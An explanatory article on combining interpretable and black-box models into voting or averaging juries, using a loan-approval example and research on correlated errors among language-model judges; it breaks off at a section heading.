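# Juries of interpretable and black-box models: how they work, when they are more reliable, and what they cost

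## What a jury of interpretable and black-box models is

A jury of models is a group of differently built models that assess the same case, with a rule for combining their outputs. The case might be a loan application, a medical scan or a chatbot's answer. Engineers also call the group an ensemble or a panel, and each member is a juror. In a mixed jury, people can follow how the interpretable models produce their outputs, but not how the black-box models do. Supporters expect a mixed jury to make fewer errors and to provide a warning when its members disagree.

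### One loan application, three models

Gadzinski and Castello (2022), in *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions*, describe a decision tree for short-term loans with only two questions. The lender first refuses applicants who have not held their current job for more than five years, then refuses any who have ever defaulted, and approves the rest.

A lender could add a points score as a second juror. *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Hanselle, Heid and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of score, which adds points for each feature a case has and compares the total with a threshold. For example, the lender might give 3 points for more than five years in the job, 4 for a clean repayment record, 2 for having savings and 2 for owning a home, and lend at 6 points or more.

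The third juror is a neural network. It passes everything the lender knows about the applicant through layers of weighted sums, with weights fitted to past loans during training, and outputs a probability of default. The lender refuses the loan if that probability is above 50%.

In a fictional example, an applicant has seven years in the same job, a clean record, no savings and a rented flat. The tree's verdict is to lend, and so is the score's, at 7 points. The network's verdict is to refuse, because it puts the risk of default at 58%. A split like this could easily happen. Gadzinski and Castello trained ten networks on data from 4,445 British loans, and a clean record lowered the predicted risk by much only when the applicant also had some savings. The two-question tree doesn't use savings. The score does, but it gives the same 4 points for a clean record regardless of savings.

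The tree and the score are interpretable models, meaning that a person can read and follow the whole decision rule. Gadzinski and Castello's definition includes being able to work out the model's output by hand, which a loan officer could do for either model. Interpretability depends on a model's size as well as its type, since nobody can follow a weighted sum with thousands of terms. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that no all-purpose definition of interpretability exists, and points to the old finding that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two.

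The network is a black-box model because its decision rule is too complex for a person to follow. Rudin also applies the term to models that a company keeps secret. Publishing a secret points score would make it readable, but an applicant still could not understand a neural network if the lender published all its weights.

### Explaining the network's verdict

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) points out that lenders have to tell people why they turned them down. The lender can read the reasons directly from the tree and the score. For the network, it needs a post hoc explanation, which is an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. This may be a similar past case or the smallest change that would have reversed the decision.

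Faithfulness is how well such an explanation matches what the model computes. Rudin argues that it can never be perfect, because an explanation that matched the network everywhere would be an equivalent model that people could read, and the lender would no longer need the network. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions even though the original model doesn't use race.

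The commonest kind of post hoc explanation is a feature attribution. It gives each input feature a number for how much that feature pushed the output up or down. Three ways of finding the numbers come up again and again:

- LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, makes many altered copies of the application, records the network's output for each, and fits a short weighted sum to those outputs, with the copies closest to the original counting most.
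- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from the model's average output, reveals the features one at a time, and credits each with the change it brings, averaged over every possible order.
- Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. The best known, integrated gradients, comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) and accumulates those rates of change along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one.

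As an example of the averaging in SHAP, suppose the network's average output is a 30% risk and only two features matter for our applicant, a clean record and missing savings. If the clean record comes first, the risk falls to 22%, and the missing savings then raise it to 58%. If the missing savings come first, the risk rises to 60%, and the clean record then lowers it to 58%. The savings add 36 points in one order and 30 in the other, so their attribution is +33. The record's attribution is the average of −8 and −2, which is −5. The two attributions add up to 28 points, the difference between 30% and 58%.

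LIME requires only the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, while gradient methods require access to the network's internals. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same distinction. A lender with a mixed jury can run LIME or SHAP on all three jurors, but gradient methods don't work on a tree because its output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

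### What there is to combine

Most juries combine their models' verdicts into a single decision. With two votes to lend and one to refuse, a simple majority rule would approve the loan. Other rules average the models' probabilities or give more weight to the more accurate models.

A lender can also combine several explanations of one model, for example by running both LIME and SHAP on the network and merging their results. The reason to merge them is that such methods often disagree about the same model, as *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports from tests on eight models. Merging may make the explanation more stable, but it cannot make the verdict more reliable, because the verdict still comes from only one model.

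A jury can also combine its models' explanations. Banegas-Luna, Martínez-Cortés and Pérez-Sánchez (2023), in *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus*, trained five types of model on four artificial datasets. They wrote the rules behind the data, so they knew which features should rank highest. They then explained the models with several methods and merged the results with six different formulas. They left out decision trees and other rule-based models because those are already interpretable, so the experiment covers juries of black boxes but not mixed juries. Merging explanations is awkward in a mixed jury. In our loan example, the tree ignores savings and the network relies on them heavily, so an average of the two would give savings a moderate importance that is wrong for both models.

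### Votes and cascades

The jurors can vote, with each one judging every case, or they can form a cascade, in which one model decides the cases it can classify with high confidence and passes the rest to another. A lender might use the points score to decide applications far above or below the threshold, and run the network only on those in between.

*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026), which combines language models, treats cascades as a separate family meant to trade accuracy against cost. Cascades do save on cost, since a vote among nine models means running all nine. But a cascade gives up the warning that a jury is supposed to provide. When the score alone settles an application, nobody finds out whether the network would have refused it. In their own method, Gadzinski and Castello instead reordered and extended the tree using what the networks had learned,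 and the improved tree then decided alone.

### The case for mixing

The main argument for a jury is that models of different designs should fail on different cases, so the others outvote whichever one is wrong. Kohli (2026) calls this intuition "compelling" before testing it in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a paper critical of such panels. Mc Guire, Allende and Hernández add in *Herds of Dumb Models* that agreement can signal reliability, and that a jury whose members disagree can return "I don't know" where a single model would have given a wrong answer with confidence. They grouped 128 small image-recognition networks into eight herds of sixteen and accepted a label only if all eight herds gave it. On 300 test images, the herds agreed on 134 and were right on all of them, whereas each herd alone got between one and eight wrong. However, more than half the images received no label.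 All 128 networks were black boxes, so the experiment supports juries in general but doesn't show whether they should include interpretable models. Mc Guire and colleagues also say the scheme works only if the models are independent enough, which is a demanding requirement.

The argument for the readable members is that people can check them. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, quote Rudin and co-authors' line that "understandable models have understandable flaws." An officer can see at once that the two-question tree leaves out savings. People can also check the data that goes into a readable model. Rudin notes that COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict re-arrest, needs more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. A four-line score leaves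 less room for such errors, and anyone can redo the sum.

On loan data, checkable jurors are often not much less accurate than the network. They would be of little use if they were. Chen and colleagues compared models on about 10,000 real applications for home-equity credit. A points score was right on 73.6% of held-out cases, a two-layer neural network on 73.1% and a decision tree on 71.2%. The gap between the score and the network is far smaller than the variation from one test split to the next. Steland (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Thresholding for Conditionally Representative Monitoring and Classification*, used the same dataset to test a rule that compares the applicant's credit score with a threshold that depends on the size of the loan. The rule reached 72.2%, against 71.5% for a transformer, a modern type of neural network, with the same two inputs. Very short rules compare less well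 on the British loans, where Gadzinski and Castello's original tree reached 72.6% and their group of networks 78.8%. But a logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum, had the highest accuracy there, at 79.1%.

Supporters also say that several views of a case reveal more than a single view does. Vidal and Ferry describe what statisticians call the Rashomon effect: on many problems, several models are almost equally accurate but rely on different features. Explaining one of them gives only one of several defensible accounts. Seeing all three verdicts would show our applicant that the refusal depends on which model the lender happened to choose.

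Vidal and Ferry, however, conclude that if many models are equally accurate, a lender can simply pick a readable one. Rudin goes further and would stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. For a mixed jury, this is the hardest objection to answer. The network is worth including only if it is right on some applications that the tree and the score get wrong, and only if the combining rule follows it on those applications without also adopting its mistakes on others.

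### The design in CSIRO's catalogue

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, maintains the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of reusable designs for building AI systems responsibly. One entry, the *Multi-Model Decision-Maker*, is one of the plainest statements of the jury idea. The designer uses different models for the same task or for a single decision, then chooses how to reach a final result from their outputs. The design borrows from software engineering, where redundant components keep a system running when one fails.

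CSIRO gives three ways to settle a disagreement between the models. The system can take the majority decision, which for our applicant means a loan. It can accept a result only when all the models agree, so this application would get no automatic verdict. Or a person can look at all the outputs and decide. The entry also covers using different models in different places, such as one per region, which is closer to dividing up the work than to voting.

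The benefits CSIRO claims are reliability and fairness. The drawbacks it lists are these:

- development effort grows in proportion to the number of models;
- training several models takes more skill and expertise than training one;
- training the models and reaching a consensus among them may take longer.

All three are costs of building the system. The list leaves out the possibility that the models make the same mistakes, and the question of how to explain a joint verdict to the person who receives it. The design also doesn't require any of the models to be interpretable. One known use, an Amazon fraud-detection product, pairs a model trained on labelled examples with another that looks for anomalies without labels, so its models differ in how they are trained.

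### Better than what?

Whether a jury improves accuracy depends heavily on the comparison, and three baselines are in common use.

The easiest baseline for a jury to beat is the average juror, meaning the mean of its members' individual accuracies. The best single juror, the member with the highest accuracy, is much harder to beat. Kohli's panel of nine language models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their majority vote was 72.0% accurate, about 4.5 percentage points above the average juror's 67.5% but only 0.2 points above the best juror's 71.8%. A lender who already knows which model is best should care about the comparison with the best juror, although it is only fair if the lender picks that model on different cases from those used for the test.

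The remaining baseline is one model sampled repeatedly. Language models usually have some randomness in their output, so a user can ask one the same question several times and keep the most common answer. Comparing a jury with this baseline tests whether the jury's gain comes from having different members or just from using more computation. Rozza and colleagues made this comparison with nine small language models. Their jury scored 76.9% and its best member scored 75.0%. When that member answered each mathematics problem eight times, as the jury's members did, its score rose to 75.3%. The jury was still 1.6 points ahead, though the margin of error only just excluded zero.

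A decision tree or a points score gives the same output every time for the same input, so repeated sampling is pointless for two of the three jurors in the loan example. For the network, the nearest equivalent is to train it several times from different random starting points and average the results, as Gadzinski and Castello did with their ten networks. To find out whether the tree and the score add anything, a lender should compare the mixed jury with both a single network and an averaged group of networks.

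## How votes are pooled and when pooling beats one model

The simplest way to pool verdicts is to count them. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority vote is more reliable than the individual voters, and most later work on juries of models starts from that result.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two conditions. The first, competence, is that every juror has the same probability *p* of being right, with *p* above one half. The second, independence, is that one juror being right about a case doesn't change the probability that another is. If both hold, the majority becomes more reliable as the jury grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

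The formula adds up the chances of every outcome in which more than half the jurors are right. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, describe this as the upper tail of the binomial distribution. For an odd number of jurors *n*, it is:

P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* jurors are right. If three jurors are each right on 80% of cases, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. The majority's accuracy rises to 94.2% with five such jurors and 98.0% with nine.

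When each juror is right less than half the time, the theorem's conclusion reverses, and adding jurors makes the majority less accurate until it is almost certain to be wrong (Strnad, 2025, *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*). For example, if three jurors are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

High overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose 80% of loan applicants would repay, and each juror is right about 95% of those applicants but only 30% of the ones who would default. Each juror's overall accuracy is 82%. If three jurors err independently within each group, their majority is right 83.7% of the time, but it catches only 21.6% of the defaulters, compared with 30% for a single juror. A very large jury of this kind would approve almost everyone. For this reason, a later version of the theorem, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia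 of Philosophy, requires each juror to be right more often than not whichever answer is true.

Independence is the harder condition to meet because models often share errors. Kohli estimated that the panel of nine language models carried only about as much information as two independent ones. The calculations below assume independence, so they show the best case for pooling.

### Two weak jurors and a strong one

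Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that all jurors are equally competent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls unequal competence the main threat to the idea that larger groups are more reliable, and a jury that mixes interpretable and black-box models can easily have members of unequal competence.

Suppose the network in the loan example is right on 90% of applications, while the tree and the points score are right on 70% each. (These figures are invented, and the gaps on the real loan data were much smaller.) A simple majority differs from the network only when the tree and the score both vote against it. This can help or hurt:

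- The network is wrong and both of the others are right on 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 4.9% of applications, so the majority corrects those mistakes.
- The network is right and both of the others are wrong on 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 8.1% of applications, so the majority introduces new mistakes.

The majority is right 86.8% of the time, 3.2 percentage points less than the network alone, so the lender would do better to use only the network. Comparing the jury with its average juror, which is right 76.7% of the time, would hide this loss, because the jury would seem to have gained ten points.

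To find the break-even point, let *q* be the accuracy of both the tree and the score. The corrections equal the new mistakes when 0.1 × q² = 0.9 × (1 − q)², which gives q/(1 − q) = 3, so *q* is 75%. The majority is more accurate than the network only when *q* is above this threshold. The threshold rises with the network's accuracy, reaching 81.3% for a network that is 95% accurate.

Feld and Grofman observe that the practical problem in group decisions is often whether adding particular members will improve the result or make it worse. The answer depends on the voting rule as well as the members, because a lender doesn't have to give every juror one vote.

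### Weighting votes by log-odds

The best weight for each vote depends on how much that vote should change the lender's mind. Suppose that "lend" and "refuse" are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. A juror with accuracy *p* votes to lend with probability *p* if lending is correct and 1 − *p* if refusing is correct. A vote to lend therefore multiplies the odds in favour of lending by *p*/(1 − *p*), and a vote to refuse divides them by the same number.

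When the jurors are independent, the lender can multiply all these factors together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(odds in favour of lending) = Σ ± ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), with a plus for each vote to lend and a minus for each vote to refuse

The lender weights each juror's vote by ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the juror being right, where p is its probability of being right. The lender approves the loan if the sum of the weighted votes is positive. Nitzan and Paroush published this rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). No other rule makes fewer errors under these assumptions, because this one always picks the more probable verdict.

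A juror with 50% accuracy gets a weight of zero, and one below 50% gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the opposite answer. A juror at 70% gets 0.85 and one at 90% gets 2.20. The tree and the score have a combined weight of 1.69, less than the network's 2.20, so the weighted jury always gives the network's verdict and is exactly 90% accurate.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that the weighted vote is strictly more accurate than the best single juror unless that juror's weight is at least as large as all the others' weights combined. If a network has two partners that are each 70% accurate, its weight equals their combined weight when it is 84.5% accurate. Below that accuracy, any two jurors outweigh the third, so the weighted vote is the same as a simple majority. In a jury of three competent models, then, the best rule is always either to count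 votes equally or to follow the best juror.

Weighting can help more in larger juries. If the lender added a third independent juror at 70%, the three weak jurors would have a combined weight of 2.54 and could overrule the network when they all disagreed with it. Accuracy would rise to 91.0%. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* (Shapley and Grofman) gives an example with two jurors at 90% and three at 60%. The best juror alone is right 90.0% of the time, and a simple majority is right 87.7% of the time. Log-odds weights raise accuracy to 92.7%, because the three weak jurors then affect the result only when the two strong ones disagree.

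Even when the weak jurors can't change the verdict, their votes affect how much the lender should trust it. The odds that the network is right are 9 × 7/3 × 7/3 = 49 to 1 if both agree with it, but only 81 to 49 if both disagree.

| Votes of the tree and the score | Share of applications | Chance that the network is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both agree with the network | 45% | 98% |
| One agrees and one dissents | 42% | 90% |
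| Both dissent | 13% | 62% |

Our applicant belongs in the last row. If the lender passed all such cases to a loan officer, the network would be right on 94.1% of the rest. The jury is useful here as a warning, even though voting doesn't improve accuracy.

These figures assume that good and bad loans are equally common. If 80% of applicants repay, the odds of repayment start at 4 to 1, which adds ln 4 = 1.39 to every applicant's sum. For our applicant, the total becomes 1.39 + 1.69 − 2.20 = 0.88, so the verdict changes to "lend".

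For questions with more than two possible answers, Ai and colleagues derive a weight of ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)) for each juror, where *K* is the number of possible answers and *p* is the juror's accuracy. On a four-way multiple-choice question, a juror that is right 40% of the time gets a positive weight because random guessing would be right only 25% of the time.

### When the accuracies are uncertain

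The formula requires each juror's true accuracy, but a lender has only an estimate from past cases. If the network was right on 90 of 100 test loans, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so its true accuracy could be 84%. In that case, a simple majority vote would be slightly more accurate than the network alone.

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) analyses what happens when estimates replace the jurors' true accuracies. Log-odds weights still work well with plenty of test cases, but they can go badly wrong with few. For example, a juror that happened to be right on all ten of its test cases would get an infinite weight and decide every vote. A cruder weight of p − ½ avoids this, but it gives too little weight to a single very good juror. In the loan example, it gives the network 0.4 and the other two jurors 0.2 each, so the vote is tied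 whenever both disagree with the network.

Estimating accuracy also requires labels, meaning cases where the lender knows the right answer. Loans may take years to provide them. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 for estimating accuracy without labels. They designed it for human annotators, but it works in the same way for models, and *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) applies it to a group of seizure detectors. *DAiSEE* (2016), which describes a collection of video clips that annotators rated for boredom and engagement, lists the steps:

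1. Estimate the correct answer to each case from all the jurors' votes.
2. Compare each juror with those answers to estimate its error rates.
3. Estimate the answers again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results settle.

The full method estimates separate error rates for each true answer. For a lender, that means one rate for applicants who would repay and another for those who would default.

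Jurors' accuracy can be estimated from how often they agree, even when none of the correct answers are known. Suppose each juror is equally accurate on good and bad loans, and let *a* = 2p − 1, where p is the juror's accuracy, so that *a* is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect juror. Two independent jurors then agree in (1 + a₁a₂)/2 of cases. In the loan example, the network agrees with the tree on 66% of applications and with the score on 66%, while the tree and the score agree on 58%. The three products of the *a* values are therefore 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16. Multiplying the network's two products and dividing by the third gives a² = 0.64 for the network, so its *a* is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 70% for each of the others.

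The square root also has a negative solution. Jurors with accuracies of 10%, 30% and 30% would agree with each other exactly as often, so agreement rates alone can't determine which solution is right. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to panels of language models, picks the solution that better fits the majority votes. This works only if the majority is usually right.

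The method also assumes that the jurors' votes are independent given the true answer. Suppose the tree and the score shared many of their errors and agreed on 82% of applications instead of 58%, with everything else the same. The calculation would then estimate the network's accuracy at 70% and that of the two weak jurors at 90%, reversing their true accuracies. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that without independence, votes alone cannot determine the error rates of language models. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proposes modelling the dependence directly. Even a small set of labelled cases is a valuable check on a mixed jury's results.

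### Averaging probabilities

Counting votes discards information, because a network that puts the risk of default at 51% and one that puts it at 99% both vote to refuse. If the jurors produce probabilities, the lender can average those instead and compare the result with the threshold. A decision tree can also supply a probability, which is the share of past borrowers on the same branch who defaulted.

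Suppose the tree gives our applicant a 20% risk and the score gives 30%. With the network's 58%, the average is 36%, so the lender approves the loan, as it would under a simple majority vote. For another applicant, the three estimates might be 35%, 40% and 95%, which average 56.7%. The lender would then refuse the loan, although two of the three models voted to approve it. Averaging lets one confident model outweigh two less confident ones, which helps only if its confidence is justified.

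When jurors agree, an average also gives a less extreme probability than a log-odds sum. If three jurors each give a verdict an 80% chance of being right, the average is 80%. The log-odds sum gives odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98.5%, which is correct if the jurors are independent and each is right 80% of the time. The sum treats each juror's vote as new evidence, while the average treats the votes as estimates of the same number. The average is often safer when jurors have learned from much the same data.

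### What averaging guarantees

Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed in 1994 exactly how much averaging gains. They measured error as the squared distance between a prediction and the truth. Let *vᵢ* be juror *i*'s prediction, *v̄* the average of all the predictions and *y* the truth, which is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. Each juror's error splits into two parts:

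vᵢ − y = (vᵢ − v̄) + (v̄ − y)

Now square both sides and average over the jurors. The squares produce a cross term, 2(v̄ − y) times the average of (vᵢ − v̄). That average is zero, because the jurors' distances above and below their own mean cancel out. Rearranging what remains gives:

(v̄ − y)² = average of (vᵢ − y)² − average of (vᵢ − v̄)²

The error of the averaged prediction equals the jurors' average error minus the spread of their predictions. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves the same result for weighted averages. The spread can't be negative, so the averaged prediction's error is never higher than the jurors' average error. If the jurors all give the same prediction, the spread is zero and averaging doesn't reduce the error. The lender can measure the spread without labels because it doesn't depend on *y*.

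The result does not guarantee that the jury beats its best juror, and for our applicant one juror does much better than the jury whether the applicant repays or defaults. The predictions are 0.58, 0.20 and 0.30, with a spread of 0.026. If the applicant repays, the averaged prediction has a squared error of 0.130, lower than the jurors' average of 0.155 but well above the tree's 0.04. If the applicant defaults, the averaged prediction has an error of 0.410, lower than the jurors' average of 0.435 but far above the network's 0.176.

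Over many applications, the jury can still have a lower error than its best juror, because different jurors may be closest on different cases. This happens only when the spread is larger than the gap between the average juror's error and the best juror's. Suppose the network's squared error over many loans is 0.10 and the other two jurors' errors are 0.16 each. The average is 0.14, so the spread must exceed 0.04 for the jury to beat the network alone. Adding a weak juror widens the gap, so that juror must also increase the spread enough to make up for it.

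Disagreement is therefore not worth pursuing for its own sake. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) compared groups of small neural networks with groups of larger ones at recognising handwritten digits. The small networks disagreed more, but the larger ones made fewer errors as a group because each was more accurate. In another experiment, they added more decision trees of the same type to a group that predicted house prices, and the whole improvement came from greater diversity.

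Wood and colleagues also warn that people often cite Krogh and Vedelsby's result as the reason all ensembles work, although it covers only squared error with a plain or weighted average. For cross-entropy, a common measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes, the equivalent result requires a geometric mean of the probabilities. There is no such guarantee for right-or-wrong verdicts. If two of three jurors are wrong about a case, their average error rate on it is two-thirds, but the majority vote's error rate is 100%.

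In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best mix of language models to forecast world events. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. On their scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. For each question they averaged five forecasts from a pool of five models. The best mix took two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only third best alone, but leaving it out lowered the score by about 1.7 points, more than leaving out any other model. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other.

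This fits the theory well, but it is weak evidence about how much a jury gains. The team chose the best mix on the same 113 questions they used to score it, which inflates its score, and they reported no margins of error. They also allowed at most three forecasts per model, so the search over mixes of five forecasts could not have chosen a single model.

### Stacking

The remaining option is to learn the combining rule from data. Wolpert introduced this method, called stacking, in *Stacked generalization* (1992). A second model learns to predict the right answer from the jurors' outputs.

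To stack the loan jury, a lender could divide its past loans into five parts, train the jurors on four of them and record their predictions for the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives predictions for every past loan from jurors that never trained on it. The lender then fits a combining model, such as a logistic regression, to those predictions and the known outcomes. It retrains the jurors on all the loans and passes their predictions for new applications to the combining model. The lender needs held-out predictions to fit the combining model because a network that had memorised its training loans would look almost perfect on them, and the combining model would then give the other jurors little or no weight.

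If the jurors are independent and each is as accurate on good loans as on bad ones, a logistic regression on their votes should recover the log-odds weights, plus a constant for the base rate. Unlike the log-odds formula, the regression can also adjust for jurors that are not independent. If the tree and the score usually make the same mistakes, the regression will give them less combined weight than the formula would.

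Krogh and Vedelsby similarly chose the weights that minimised the average error minus the spread, estimating each network's error from examples held out of its training. They note that the best weight for a juror can be zero if the juror is inaccurate or too similar to the rest. In a test with five small networks learning a simple wave-shaped function from 200 examples, the fitted weights gave a clearly lower error than equal weights.

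Stacking can work better than a plain average when one juror is much stronger than the others, because the combining model can give that juror all the weight. With enough labelled cases, a stacked jury should therefore be about as accurate as its best juror, or more so. With few cases, the combining model may fit noise in the data, and equal weights or the best juror alone can be more accurate.

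## How shared errors limit a jury

Weighted votes and stacking can use the information in the jurors' verdicts well, but they can't add to it. If three jurors always err on the same applications, the lender learns no more from all three than from one, whatever the combining rule. Real juries fall between that extreme and full independence. The effective number of votes measures how much information the jurors provide together, and the all-wrong rate is the share of cases on which none of them is right.

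### The effective number of votes

Suppose *k* jurors are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have the same correlation *r*. The correlation is 0 if one juror's mistakes are unrelated to another's, and 1 if the two always err together. Write each juror's result on a case as 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer, and let σ² be the variance of that number. The average over *k* jurors then has a variance of σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k, whereas the average over *n* independent jurors has a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives:

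effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The statistician Leslie Kish gave this formula in a 1965 book on survey sampling, and Kohli applied it to language models. Kohli's nine models had a mean error correlation of 0.391. The denominator is therefore 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.128, and the nine jurors count as 9/4.128 = 2.18 independent votes. As the jury grows, this count approaches 1/r, so at this correlation no jury can count as more than 2.56 independent votes.

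| Jurors | r = 0.1 | r = 0.391 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.68 | 1.03 |
| 9 | 5.00 | 2.18 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 2.52 | 1.05 |

A correlation of 0.95 is realistic for a jury made up of one model asked repeatedly. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models, and the accuracy of one small Qwen3 model rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

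### Nine language models, about two votes

Kohli's nine models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. They judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. MNLI and SNLI ask how one sentence relates to another, and AlphaNLI asks which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. A hundred people had labelled each of these items, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct. The models also judged 1,000 items from RewardBench, which asks which of two chatbot replies is better.

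To estimate how well independent jurors would have done, Kohli measured how often each model gave each answer for each correct label, separately for items of low, medium and high difficulty, then simulated juries by drawing the nine votes independently at those rates. On MNLI, the simulated jury was right about 94% of the time and the real jury 72.0% of the time, a gap of 22 percentage points. Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of that gap, or 13.5% when Kohli sorted the items into ten difficulty levels instead of three.

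| Dataset | Effective votes | Jury | Best juror | Jury if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

By a rough calculation, the accuracy on MNLI fits the estimate of "about two votes." The average juror was right 67.5% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, two independent jurors of that accuracy who settle ties with a coin toss would also be right 67.5% of the time, and three would be right 75.2% of the time. The real jury of nine had an accuracy between these two figures.

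Agreement was also a weaker sign of correctness than it would be among nine independent jurors. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas independent jurors would have been right almost every time. Agreement still separated safer cases from riskier ones, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of items where at least one model dissented. But all nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of those items they gave the same wrong answer, so a system that accepted every unanimous verdict would have accepted these errors.

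Changing how the votes were combined recovered little of the shortfall. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates the jurors' error rates without labels, lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI to 89.5%. The AlphaNLI gain closed about a tenth of that dataset's shortfall, the best result from any stable method. Weighting the votes by accuracy added 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other datasets. Weights designed to offset the correlations closed a fifth of the shortfall on RewardBench but made the jury worse on AlphaNLI. On MNLI, dropping a juror often helped more. Removing any one of six models improved the jury, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro improved it by 1.3 points.

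Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness barely changed the effective number of votes. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem either, since each of the three most strongly correlated pairs contained models from two companies.

Some of the shared errors are defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. Of the 51 items that every model got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the people had chosen the models' answer. Ambiguity can't explain all of the shared errors, though, because the effective number rose only to 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

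A larger jury did no better. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models on the same three datasets and found that they amounted to between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. When the aim was to reproduce the whole spread of human answers instead of the most common one, the 32 models were worth between 2.3 and 3.75 human annotators. In juries of the five or seven most accurate models, replacing at most two members with weaker but less similar models raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 points.

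A jury with few effective votes can still outperform its best member, provided that no juror is far more accurate than the rest. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judge configurations that checked labels for online shopping. Their mean error correlation was 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge.

### Stronger models make more similar mistakes

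Models outside Kohli's panel also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a separate leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

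Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture matched more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with a measure that also accounts for the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

Some of this pattern may come from the questions rather than the models. A strong model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining errors fall on questions with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key, and other strong models are likely to err there too. Whatever the cause, replacing every juror with a better one raises each juror's accuracy but may leave fewer errors that the other jurors can correct.

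### Cases that every juror gets wrong

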